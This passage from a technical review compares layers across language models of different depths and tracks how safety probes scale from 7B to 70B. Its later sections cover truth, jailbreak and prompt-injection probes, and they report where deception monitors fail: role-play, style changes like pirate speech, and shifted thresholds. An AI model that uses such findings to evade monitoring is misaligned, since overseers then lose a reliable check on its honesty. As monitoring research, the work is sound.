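Wolfram and Schein report that the diagonal is statistically significant for every pair of models. For this they need a definition of "near the diagonal" that works for a rectangular table. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one m, their generalised diagonal contains every cell where

j ≤ i ≤ j + (n − m)

Here i is the layer in the deeper model and j is the layer in the shallower one. The test compares the mean score inside this region with the mean score outside it.

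Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the cells are not independent, as a simple t-test would assume. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each matrix into blocks of 5 × 5 cells and build a new matrix from randomly drawn blocks, which keeps the local similarity but destroys the large-scale pattern. They do this 100,000 times per pair of models and count how often the scrambled matrix has as large a difference as the real one. The highest p-value for any pair is 0.005 with these blocks and 0.015 with blocks of 10 × 10.

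The permitted region is too large for the test to distinguish an exactly proportional match between layers from a curved one. With 80 and 32 layers, n − m is 48, so each layer of the small model can match any of 49 layers in the large one. The region covers 49 × 32 = 1,568 of the matrix's 2,560 cells, or 61%. Layer 4 of the small model, for example, can match any layer from 4 to 52 of the large one, which includes both its one-to-one match (layer 4) and its proportional match (layer 10). The test can still reject the idea that layers match in no particular order, because the region excludes the two corners where an early layer would be paired with a late one.

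The test is much stricter for models of similar depth. When the models have 32 and 42 layers, each layer has 11 permitted partners, and the region covers 26% of the cells. The test is therefore least informative for comparing 7B with 70B. A more informative version would compare the mean scores within, say, three layers of each of the two candidate lines.

### Linear maps between two Qwen models

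Csordás and colleagues measured correspondence in a different way, by trying to predict one model's activations from the other's. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 48, and fitted a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. That makes 1,344 maps. For a map f from layer m of the small model to layer l of the large one, the error is

‖h(l, 14B) − f(h(m, 1.5B))‖ / ‖h(l, 14B)‖

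where h is the residual stream. An error of 0 means perfect prediction. The method requires two models with the same tokenizer, and Csordás and colleagues add that they should have been trained independently, since distillation would make the large model's activations easier to predict for uninteresting reasons.

This tests whether a deeper model's extra layers do new work or spread the same work over smaller steps. If they did new work, only about 28 of the large model's 48 layers should be predictable from the small model. Instead, the errors are lowest between layers at the same relative depth, forming a clear diagonal. If the first 15 layers matched one to one, layer 15 of the small model would pair with layer 15 of the large one rather than layer 26, and the resulting bend in the diagonal should be visible.

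This is better evidence for the proportional rule than the significance test is, but it comes from one pair of models whose depths differ by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.5 for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. Memory limits kept Csordás and colleagues from using the larger Llama models. Low prediction error is also a fairly imprecise way to match layers, because the residual stream is a running total. Layer 30 still contains most of what layer 27 contained, so a map that predicts one will predict the other nearly as well.

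### What the extra layers do

The late layers of a 70B model are hard to tell apart for a similar reason. Csordás and colleagues showed that each layer in the second half of Llama-3.1-70B changes the residual stream relatively little. A text therefore keeps mostly the same neighbours from one layer to the next. The same researchers also applied the model's output layer directly to the residual stream at each depth to get a provisional prediction of the next token. From about the midpoint, the overlap between its five most likely tokens and the final five begins to rise sharply, so a rough version of the final prediction already exists.

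Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested how much the late layers matter by deleting blocks of them and then briefly retraining the model to repair the damage. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half its layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, collapsed to the level of guessing. The limit was 35% for Mistral-7B and only 20% for models from the first Qwen series. If the share of layers that can be removed differs between families, matching layers across families by proportional depth is risky. The late layers still matter, though, because deleting any of them hurt mathematical reasoning, and the error in predicting ordinary text grew steadily with each layer removed.

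*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) derives a prediction from each of the two accounts of extra depth. If deeper models add new stages on top of old ones, models of different depths should have similar early layers at the same layer number, which is the one-to-one pattern. If deeper models take smaller steps, the change made by each layer should shrink as the number of layers grows. The paper measures the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia models of several depths. The first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees in all the models. The layers in between turn it by a small angle, and the average of that angle falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth.

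So the very ends of the model match by layer number and the rest by proportion. This changes the proportional rule only slightly: if layer 1 is matched to layer 1, layer 32 to layer 80, and the others are spaced evenly, the partner of layer 4 moves from layer 10 to layer 9. This small adjustment does not support a one-to-one match that lasts for 15 layers. *DepthBench* (2026) likewise finds that the first few layers matter in almost every architecture, and warns that they can dominate a statistic averaged over the whole model. A matrix's high average score may therefore be due in large part to a few cells in one corner.

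Liu and colleagues also found that successive middle layers push the residual stream in largely unrelated directions. They take this as a sign that many layers estimate the same thing with different errors, which partly cancel out. If so, a middle layer of a small model has no single counterpart in a large one, and any of a dozen neighbouring layers may match it about equally well. The evidence for this explanation is less direct because it relies on a comparison with toy networks.

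Studies also disagree about whether models use the same layers for the same kind of work regardless of difficulty. Csordás and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B questions that require more or fewer steps of reasoning, and found that the model didn't rely more on later layers for harder questions. But *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that, on a task about chains of relations, models use more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain gets longer. The effect is strongest in models trained further with fewer constraints. If depth use varies with difficulty, the matching layer may vary too, and a matrix built from easy texts could give the wrong matching layer for hard ones.

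### Correcting the scores for width and depth

Both similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated layers, and CKA can be well above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA grows with d/n, the width divided by the number of texts. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

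With 2,048 texts and widths of 4,096 and 8,192, as in the 8B and 70B Llama models, linear CKA would be about 0.73 even if the activations were pure noise, spread evenly over every dimension and unrelated between the models. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the true chance level is lower, but the only way to know how much lower is to measure it.

Searching for the best match adds to the problem, because the highest of 2,560 scores will be high partly by chance, more so than the highest of 1,024 scores from two 32-layer models. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit on this excess that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from 1,024 to 2,560 pairs raises that limit by only 6%, so width is the bigger worry at this scale.

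Their correction handles both at once.

1. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the score for one pair of layers or the highest score in the matrix.
2. Shuffle the texts of one model, so that each text now corresponds to a random other text, and use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Compute the same statistic again, and repeat with about 200 shuffles.
4. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the results exceed, and replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

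Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the claim that representations converge as models grow, by comparing language models with vision models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Larger models seem to be more alike in which inputs they place close together, but most of the evidence that their overall geometry converges came from their width and depth.

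These errors affect the choice of a match for one layer less than they affect comparisons of whole models. All 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B have the same width, so chance raises their scores by similar amounts and usually doesn't change which layer scores highest. A researcher can also use a debiased version of CKA, as Murphy and Brostow (2026) did in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* to compare words across 23 language models. Shuffling the words brought their score down to 0.002. Scores still depend on other choices, such as limiting extreme activation values before the comparison, which raised their average score in late layers from 0.76 to 0.88. They sampled every model at 16 evenly spaced depths, so they assumed the proportional rule and their results can't be used to test it.

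### From a matrix to a pairing

There are three main ways to pair layers using a matrix of scores. To see how they differ, suppose that comparing a three-layer model with a four-layer model gives these scores.

| | Large 1 | Large 2 | Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Small 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Small 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The simplest method takes the highest score in each row. It pairs small layer 1 with large layer 1, small layer 2 with large layer 4, and small layer 3 with large layer 3. These pairs are out of order, and large layer 2 is unmatched. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, object that the pairs also depend on which model one starts from. Here, starting from the large model would pair large layer 2 with small layer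 1, which was paired with large layer 1 when starting from the small model. When scores are nearly equal, as in the late layers of a 70B model, a little noise can change the pairs.

A second method forces the pairs to stay in order. It looks for a path from the top left cell to the bottom right one that moves only right, down or diagonally, and picks the path with the highest total. *Conditional Deep Canonical Time Warping* (2024) describes the general technique, dynamic time warping, which people use to line up two recordings of the same speech at different speeds. The number of possible paths grows exponentially, but dynamic programming finds the best one by visiting each cell once. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to layers with this rule:

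D(i, j) = S(i, j) + max{ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j) − γδ, D(i, j−1) − γδ }

S(i, j) is the similarity score, D(i, j) is the best total for any path ending at cell (i, j), and δ = |i/L − j/L′| is the distance from equal relative depth. In the example, with γ = 0, the best path pairs small layer 1 with large layers 1 and 2, layer 2 with layers 2 and 3, and layer 3 with layers 3 and 4, for a total of 2.95. The networks in that study process graphs rather than text, but the path calculation needs only a matrix of similarity scores. A test of the proportional rule should keep γ at 0, because the penalty pulls the path toward equal relative depth.

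The third method, optimal transport, can match each layer to several others. Each of the L small layers distributes a weight of 1/L, and each of the L′ large layers must receive exactly 1/L′. Among all ways of doing this, the method picks the one with the lowest average dissimilarity between matched layers, weighted by the amount sent. If dissimilarity is 1 minus the score, small layer 1 in the example sends three quarters of its weight to large layer 1 and the rest to layer 2. Small layer 2 divides its weight equally between layers 2 and 4, and small layer 3 sends three quarters to layer 3 and the rest to layer 4. The method matches every layer, but it still doesn't guarantee that the matches follow layer order.

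Shah and Khosla use a two-level version. An inner step matches the dimensions of two layers to measure how much they differ, and an outer step uses those measurements to match the layers. They found smooth diagonal pairings between Llama and Qwen models of 0.5B to 3B parameters, whereas taking the best match for each layer gave noisy pairings. They stress that the method does not impose this order.

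The method does impose the proportion, though, because each layer of a 32-layer model must supply exactly 2.5 layers' worth of weight to an 80-layer one. If the plan keeps the layers in order, layer 1 of the small model has to cover layers 1, 2 and half of layer 3 in the large one, layer 2 has to cover the next two and a half, and so on. These rules make a one-to-one match of the first 15 layers impossible, even if the scores strongly favour it. The diagonals are therefore good evidence that layers correspond in order, but they don't show the shape of the curve.

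The scores also suggest that exact pairing makes only a small difference, and that using several layers at once helps about as much as using the right ones. Shah and Khosla tested each plan by reconstructing one model's activations from the other's on new texts. Between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, their plan reached a correlation of 0.558. Assigning the layers' plans at random gave 0.510, and matching each layer to its single best counterpart gave 0.505. Across six pairs of models, their plan beat random assignment by between 0.009 and 0.048.

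The inner step also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the width, and Shah and Khosla didn't use models larger than 3B. For a 7B and a 70B model, it is more practical to skip that step and run the outer one on a matrix of nearest-neighbour scores, which takes very little computation.

Whatever the method, a single number is a poor summary of the result. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), which pairs the layers of a model's speech and text processing, reports both the R² of a straight line fitted to the best-match curve and the share of neighbouring layers that have the same best match. R² alone can be high even when the curve bends sharply. If the first 16 of a model's 32 layers each match one layer in the other model and the remaining 16 each match four, a straight line still fits the curve with an R² of 0.92. It is better to plot the curve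 next to the proportional line.

### Choosing the layer in practice

None of these studies tested whether a probe or steering direction works better in a 70B model at the layer chosen from a matrix than at the proportional layer. Until someone does, the matrix is best used to decide where to search. It is most useful when there are no labels for the large model, or when a researcher has to choose a pair of layers before fitting a map between them. When labels are available, testing the layers directly is better.

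1. **Start at the proportional layer.** For layer 19 of 28 this is layer 54 of 80. If the small model's layer is in its first half, include the same layer number as well, in case early layers match one to one. For layer 8 of 32 that means searching from layer 8 of the large model to well above layer 20.

2. **Sweep a window around it.** The truth probe's best layer was ten layers from the predicted one, so a window of 12 layers either side is a reasonable minimum for a probe. Testing every third layer from 42 to 66 takes nine probes and comes within a layer of the best one. The refusal direction in Qwen2.5-72B failed at layer 40 and worked at layer 60, so steering calls for about 20 layers either side. If the best result is at the edge of the window, widen it.

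3. **Choose the layer on validation data.** Picking the best of many layers rewards luck, just as picking the best cell of a matrix does. If 80 layers were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent random error of 0.01, the best would look about 0.024 better than it is. That is more than the whole difference between the best layer and the last one for the truth probe at 72B. Neighbouring layers share most of their errors, so the real excess is smaller, but it isn't zero.

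4. **Report the result on test data** that played no part in training the probe or choosing the layer. Examples that differ by a word, such as the true and false versions of one statement, should stay on the same side of the split.

5. **Show the whole depth curve.** One run of the model produces the activations of all 80 layers, and for 5,000 texts they take under 7 GB. A researcher can therefore train a probe at every layer on a small sample, and save only the promising layers for the full dataset. Steering needs a new run for each layer and strength, so there a coarse grid over the full depth has to do, with a finer one near the peak.

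How performance varies across layers often matters more than which layer performs best. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found the best results at 65% of the depth in both 7B and 70B models. This match is limited support for the proportional rule, because the paper tested only four depths and performance in the large models stayed high from 25% to 65%. When performance is this flat, it is more accurate to report the range of layers in each model whose results are within measurement error of the best than to name layer 52.

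## Probes retrained on larger models

The method is the easiest thing to carry over to a 70B model, where a researcher trains a new probe with fresh labels. Several groups have tested this, and the larger model's probe is nearly always at least as accurate as the 7B model's on test data that resembles its training data. It is harder to establish how much more accurate it will be and whether it detects the same thing.

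### Places, dates and true statements in Llama 2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) was an early comparison that reached 70B. They ran tens of thousands of names, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", through Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B and saved the residual stream at the last token. They then fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from those activations. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, on names outside the training set. All are for activations taken 60% of the way through the model's layers.

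| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The scores in every row rise with model size, usually by more where the 7B model does badly. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network never raised a score by more than about 0.02 at any size, so the 7B model doesn't seem to encode the missing information in a form that only a nonlinear probe could extract.

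Moving from 7B to 70B barely improved the probes' predictions for regions left out of their training data. Gurnee and Tegmark removed all the places in one country at a time from the training data, then tested the probe on those places. Their error measure is the share of other names whose predicted positions fall closer to the true location than the name's own prediction, so guessing scores 0.5. For held-out countries, the error was 0.170 at 7B and 0.164 at 70B. For held-out US states, it was 0.192 and 0.188, although the ordinary error on US places fell from 0.144 to 0.121. Predictions of dates improved more, with the error for headlines from held-out years falling from 0.264 to 0.200.

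For truth, increasing model size does more than improve probe accuracy. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the same three Llama-2 sizes and simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They plotted the activations for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements along the two directions in which the activations vary most.

- At 7B, the statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty".
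- At 13B, true statements separate from false ones, but the two kinds of comparison separate in opposite directions. A direction that points toward truth for "larger than" points away from it for "smaller than".
- At 70B, both kinds separate along a common direction.

Probes also generalise better in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words, with each of three training methods Marks and Tegmark used. This comparison covers one model family and unusually clean statements, but it is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions about a 70B model from a 7B one. Two probes trained the same way can both be accurate on their own dataset even if one detects something close to truth and the other something narrower.

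### Six datasets and two kinds of probe

Three model sizes are too few to show how probe accuracy grows with scale. To measure this growth, Wu and Wei used 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters, and trained each probe on between 32 and a million labels.

They first tried 26 public safety datasets and found them too easy. On the 14 where they could run the check, a classifier based only on which words appear scored an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of those, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B already reached 0.90 with 32 labels. If a 7B probe is already that close to perfect, a 70B probe can't do much better, so the comparison will seem to show that model size doesn't matter.

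Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, two texts that share everything except the words that decide the label.

- **Truth** swaps the object of a fact, as in the army and Marine Corps example.
- **Sycophancy** has a user state a true or a false claim, and an assistant agree in exactly the same words. The probe must detect agreement with a false claim.
- **Policy violation** shows the same content with a policy clause that it breaks or with one that it doesn't.
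- **General harm** pairs a harmful request with a harmless twin. One pair asks about printing "twenty pound" notes and "stage money" notes.
- **Jailbreak** puts those requests inside one of 261 wrappers, mostly role-play prompts that people have used to get round a model's safety training.
- **Prompt injection** hides them in material that an AI agent might read, such as an email or a web page.

The truth dataset also uses different relations in its test statements than in its training statements. A probe might be trained on birthplaces and tested on marriages, so it can't succeed by memorising which answers go with which question.

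On each dataset they trained the last-token probe described earlier, which reads a single layer, and an all-layer probe. The all-layer probe follows a design that Cunningham and colleagues developed at Anthropic to monitor conversations as they happen, and it works as follows:

1. At every token, take the output of every layer, rescale each to the same typical size, and join them into one long vector.
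2. Multiply that vector by learned weights to get a score for the token.
3. Smooth the scores along the text, and use the highest as the score for the whole text.

The all-layer probe removes the need to choose which layers to compare, but it requires activations from every layer at every token. It also has 28 times as many weights to learn as the last-token probe at 7B (100,352) and 80 times as many at 72B (655,360).

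### How the error falls with size

With a million labels, the all-layer truth probe has an error of 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.056 on Qwen2.5-72B. If both axes use a log scale, the seven sizes lie close to a straight line. That makes the relation a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at 1B, and α sets how fast the error falls. For this task Wu and Wei found A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. The models called 7B and 72B have 7.6 and 72.7 billion parameters, which gives:

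- 7B: 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22) = 0.15 × 0.64 ≈ 0.10
- 72B: 0.15 × 72.7^(−0.22) = 0.15 × 0.39 ≈ 0.06

The measured error at 72B, 0.056, is very close to the second figure, but the 72B model is one of the seven used to fit the line, so the match is not a successful forecast. The measured error at 7B is slightly above 0.10. The share of true–false pairs that the probe ranks wrongly therefore falls from about one in ten at 7B to about one in eighteen at 72B. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86.

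The other five tasks follow the same kind of line with different constants. The table gives the errors each line implies for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, and the number of labels the probe actually needed to reach an error of 0.10.

| Task | Error multiplied per doubling | Error at 7B (line) | Error at 72B (line) | Labels for 0.10 at 7B | Labels for 0.10 at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 920 | 120 |
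| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Truth | 0.86 | 0.095 | 0.058 | not reached | 2,900 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | 0.113 | 0.071 | not reached | 20,000 |

How much a larger model helps depends on the task. From 7B to 72B, probe error falls by about 60% for general harm and sycophancy, but only by about 30% for policy violation.

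Policy violation also fits its line least well. The models fall 0.016 from the line on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for the other tasks. Wu and Wei suspect that the labels are the cause, because they mix human votes, listed categories and the judgements of language models. Wrong labels should eventually stop the error from falling, because no probe can agree with them consistently. The data don't clearly show such a limit. When they fitted a curve that levels off, it did so at an error of only 0.002, though the uncertainty extends to 0.023. In other families, the gain from size on this task nearly disappears. On Gemma-4, doubling the model's size reduces the error by only about 3%.

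Qwen2.5-7B is a slightly misleading baseline for comparisons with larger models. Probes on it required 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15 on truth, while probes on the 3B model required 8,500. On jailbreak, the 7B model's probes required 61,000 labels and the 3B model's required 23,000. Comparing only these two sizes would suggest that larger models are harder to probe.

### How many labels the larger model needs

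A second formula adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is guessing. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks toward 0 and the error approaches the E(N) of the size law. B sets how quickly this happens, and for truth it is about 3,400. With 10,000 labels:

- 7B: 0.10 + 0.40 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600) ≈ 0.14
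- 72B: 0.06 + 0.44 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 85,300) ≈ 0.08

The formula combines label count D and model size N as D√N, so a model ten times larger needs about a third as many labels to cover the same share of the distance. It predicts a halfway point of about 1,200 labels for the 7B model and 400 for the 72B model. The measured halfway points are 2,130 and 240, so the number of labels needed falls more with model size than the formula predicts. Across all 70 combinations of model size and label count, the formula's typical error is 0.03 and its largest is 0.115. That is accurate enough to plan a labelling budget, but not to distinguish between two similar designs.

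The last-token probe does better when labels are scarce. With 32 labels on Qwen2.5-72B, its AUROC is 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. The all-layer probe overtakes it at about 10,000 labels in the three largest models and about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC lead shrinks with model size, from 0.08 at 0.5B to less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B. At 70B, an all-layer truth probe is therefore barely more accurate, and the reason to prefer it is that it works token by token and needs no choice of layer.

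The crossing point can also be predicted from smaller models. Wu and Wei used models of up to 14B parameters to calculate that the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-32B would overtake the other probe at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

### How far small models can predict large ones

Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the smallest three or more models in a family and used it to predict the next larger model's error. Of these predictions, 72% were within 0.02 of the actual error and 97% were within 0.05. These figures cover only a single step up in size, typically little more than a doubling, such as 14B to 32B, whereas going from 7B to 72B is an almost tenfold increase.

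Of the 72 predictions behind these percentages, only 12 are for a 72B model, because Qwen2.5 is the only one of the five families that goes above 32B. Ten of those 12 were within 0.02, but they were also based on the most data, since the fit included all six smaller models.

A forecast error of 0.02 can be large: on general harm, it is about twice the error that the line predicts for the 72B model. Neighbouring sizes also differ so little that even a simple forecast can look good. Wu and Wei checked this by assuming that the next model would have the same error as the largest one already measured. That forecast came within 25% of the true value in 49% of cases, and the size law did so in 72%. The size law is therefore more informative, but by much less than you might expect from "97% within 0.05".

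In a separate test closer to the jump from 7B to 70B, Wu and Wei used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B to predict the error at 72B for 11 combinations of task and probe. With the largest number of labels, 73% of their predictions were within 0.02 of the actual error, compared with 18% when the 3B error was used as the prediction. Predicting the whole learning curve, with the error at every number of labels, is harder. Using models of up to 7B to predict the curves at 32B and 72B, they came within 0.02 less than half the time.

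These longer jumps are encouraging, but they come from one family, and each starts from more than one model. A result at 7B alone isn't enough to estimate both A and α. Two sizes aren't enough either, because pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, and the lowest would mean that larger models are slightly worse. The estimates settled with about four sizes covering a tenfold range. For anyone working at 7B, the most useful extra experiment is therefore to train the same probe on the family's smaller models, which takes little compute.

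### What differs between model families

The error falls much faster in some model families than in others. The table shows the results for the all-layer truth probe. Its last column extends each line over a tenfold increase in size, a range that only the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 models cover.

| Family | Sizes probed | Error multiplied per doubling | Error multiplied over tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B–9B | 0.76 | 0.39 |
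| Gemma-4 | E2B–31B | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B–72B | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| OLMo-3 | 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3 | 3B–14B | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Some of this spread is uncertain, especially for OLMo-3, where the line passes through only two points. But the difference in slope between Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5 is larger than we would get by fitting any set of consecutive Qwen2.5 models over a similar range. Predictions for a probe on another family could be badly wrong if they use the Qwen2.5 slope.

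Parameter count is also only one of the things that make truth easier for a probe to read. The Qwen3.5 line gives an error of about 0.055 at 9B, about the same as the measured error of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model from the same developer with eight times as many parameters. Training also lowers the error when size is fixed. When Wu and Wei applied the last-token probe to saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released model.

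Instruction tuning also reduces probe error. At every size of Qwen2.5, probes trained on 100,000 labels have 60% to 87% as much error on the instruction-tuned model as on the base model. Comparing a 7B base model with a 70B chat model will therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

It isn't clear whether the formula should use a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters or only those active for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Its last-token error of 0.044 lies between the 0.028 expected of an ordinary 35B model and the 0.089 expected of a 3B one.

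### Whether the better probe reads the same feature

A truth probe might work better at 72B for two different reasons. The larger model may represent truth more clearly, or it may represent more of everything, so that a probe with more than twice as many weights can predict the answer by combining other features, such as how famous the subject is and how often two names appear together.

Control tasks, which Wu and Wei did not run, can help separate these. Hewitt and Liang introduced them for probes of grammar. They gave every word an arbitrary label, trained a probe to predict it, and subtracted that probe's accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A high control score shows that the probe can succeed by recognising words. For a truth probe, one could give each person or place a random label, train on some statements about it, and test on others. If the control score rose as much as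 the truth score between 7B and 72B, the probe would simply have more to memorise in the larger model.

Their other results count against the idea that extra weights explain the gain. A probe with more weights usually needs more examples, but the all-layer probe needs fewer at 72B than at 0.5B, despite having 30 times as many weights. It gets halfway to its best error with about 3% of the labels. Replacing the last-token probe with a small neural network, which is more flexible, barely changed the AUROC on average across 13 models, so a more powerful probe on the same model doesn't produce the improvement that a larger model does.

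The width of the residual stream is harder to rule out because it grows with parameter count and, across families, predicts the all-layer probe's error about as well as parameter count does. Projecting the 72B activations down to the 7B model's 3,584 dimensions before training the probe would at least give both probes the same number of weights.

Even without memorisation, the probe may be detecting something that correlates with truth, such as how probable the text is. In a pair such as the army and the Marine Corps, the false statement is usually the less probable text, and larger models are better at recognising improbable text because they have learned more facts. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on text that has no truth value but ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where the true statement tends to be the less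 likely one, such as "The city of Paris is not in" followed by a country. Ordinary truth probes on Llama 2 therefore detect more than probability. Running the same test on the Qwen models would show whether this is also true of their probes.

It can also be unclear how many features a linear probe draws on. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) revisited the dates and places with Llama-2-7B and looked for several curved functions of time at layer 16, whereas a regression looks only for the year. For deception, *Caught in the Act* (2025) repeatedly trained a probe, deleted the direction it found, and trained another on what was left until the probes failed. The signal disappeared quickly in models below 3B, but larger models had tens to hundreds of directions related to deception. Two equally accurate probes on a 70B model may therefore rely on quite different directions.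 The higher count doesn't prove that larger models understand deception better, because wider models have more room for redundant directions.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and whether the model uses it also depends on model size. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along a probe's direction and measured how far the model moved toward treating them as true, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as confident as for a true statement). A logistic-regression probe trained on statements about cities scored 0.13 at 13B and 0.55 at 70B. A difference-of-means probe trained on the same data scored 0.77 at 13B and 0.58 at 70B. The gap between the two methods was large at 13B and small at 70B, so the best method for a small model may have no advantage on a large one.

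### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

The available evidence doesn't support the idea that a probe trained on one kind of lie detects other kinds better as models get larger. We would expect that improvement if larger models had a more general representation of deception.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models of 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. In the simplest dataset, the model answers factual questions under a system prompt that asks for either honest or deliberately false answers. The probes were almost perfect at every size, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so a task like this can't reveal an effect of size. The probes also seem to detect the instruction to deceive rather than lying itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer anyway, and the probes at 4B and 27B scored those examples as highly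 as the real lies.

Probe performance differs between model sizes when the probe is tested on another kind of deception. Kumar also built a dataset of characters who deceive during role-play, and took examples from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's answer contradicts its apparent belief. These are the AUROCs of probes tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on.

| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
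|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |

Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The last row fits this, but the others don't follow a steady trend. Several scores are also far below 0.5, whereas unrelated representations would score near 0.5. At 0.147, the probe ranks honest answers above deceptive ones 85% of the time, so it separates the two well but in reverse. This resembles the opposite directions that Marks and Tegmark saw for number comparisons at 13B, except that here it appears in the largest model.

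A poor choice of layer doesn't explain these failures. Kumar repeated the tests for the 12B and 27B models at the layer that works best for the new dataset, and the scores got slightly worse on average.

Changes of style caused another failure that looked like an effect of size. When the model answered as a pirate, in slang or in other unusual styles, probes trained on ordinary answers did much worse, and at 27B they fell to chance. Adding four of these styles to the training data restored almost all of the performance on four others, with an average AUROC of 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B, so the larger model still contained the signal. The original training data had let the probe rely on style, which happened to hurt it more at 27B. Anyone who retrains a probe on a larger model should vary the training texts before attributing a failure to the model's size.

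Some studies find that deception probes are more accurate on larger models. *Caught in the Act* reports a strong correlation between size and accuracy for arguments that the models wrote themselves. Part of this correlation may come from differences in the examples. Only 66.5% of the responses from a 1.5B Qwen model counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% from a 14B one, so the larger model's probe may have been trained on cleaner data. Using the same fixed texts for every size would remove this difference, but the models would then no longer be lying themselves.

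Probes still transfer poorly between datasets at 70B. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested probes at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on six datasets. Their AUROC averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and they did worse than chance in 6 of the 30 pairings of different training and test datasets. A single direction computed from contrasting personas, without training a classifier, averaged 0.916 on unseen datasets. Changing the examples and method made a larger difference here than moving from 7B to 72B makes to any probe error in the six-task table.

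A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable detector. On one dataset, a probe in *The Geometry of Lies* ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.936, yet at the benchmark's fixed threshold it caught none of the 139 lies. The scores had shifted as a group, which changes which answers score above the threshold but not how they rank. A threshold chosen at 7B is even less likely to suit a new probe at 70B, so it needs to be recalibrated on the larger model.

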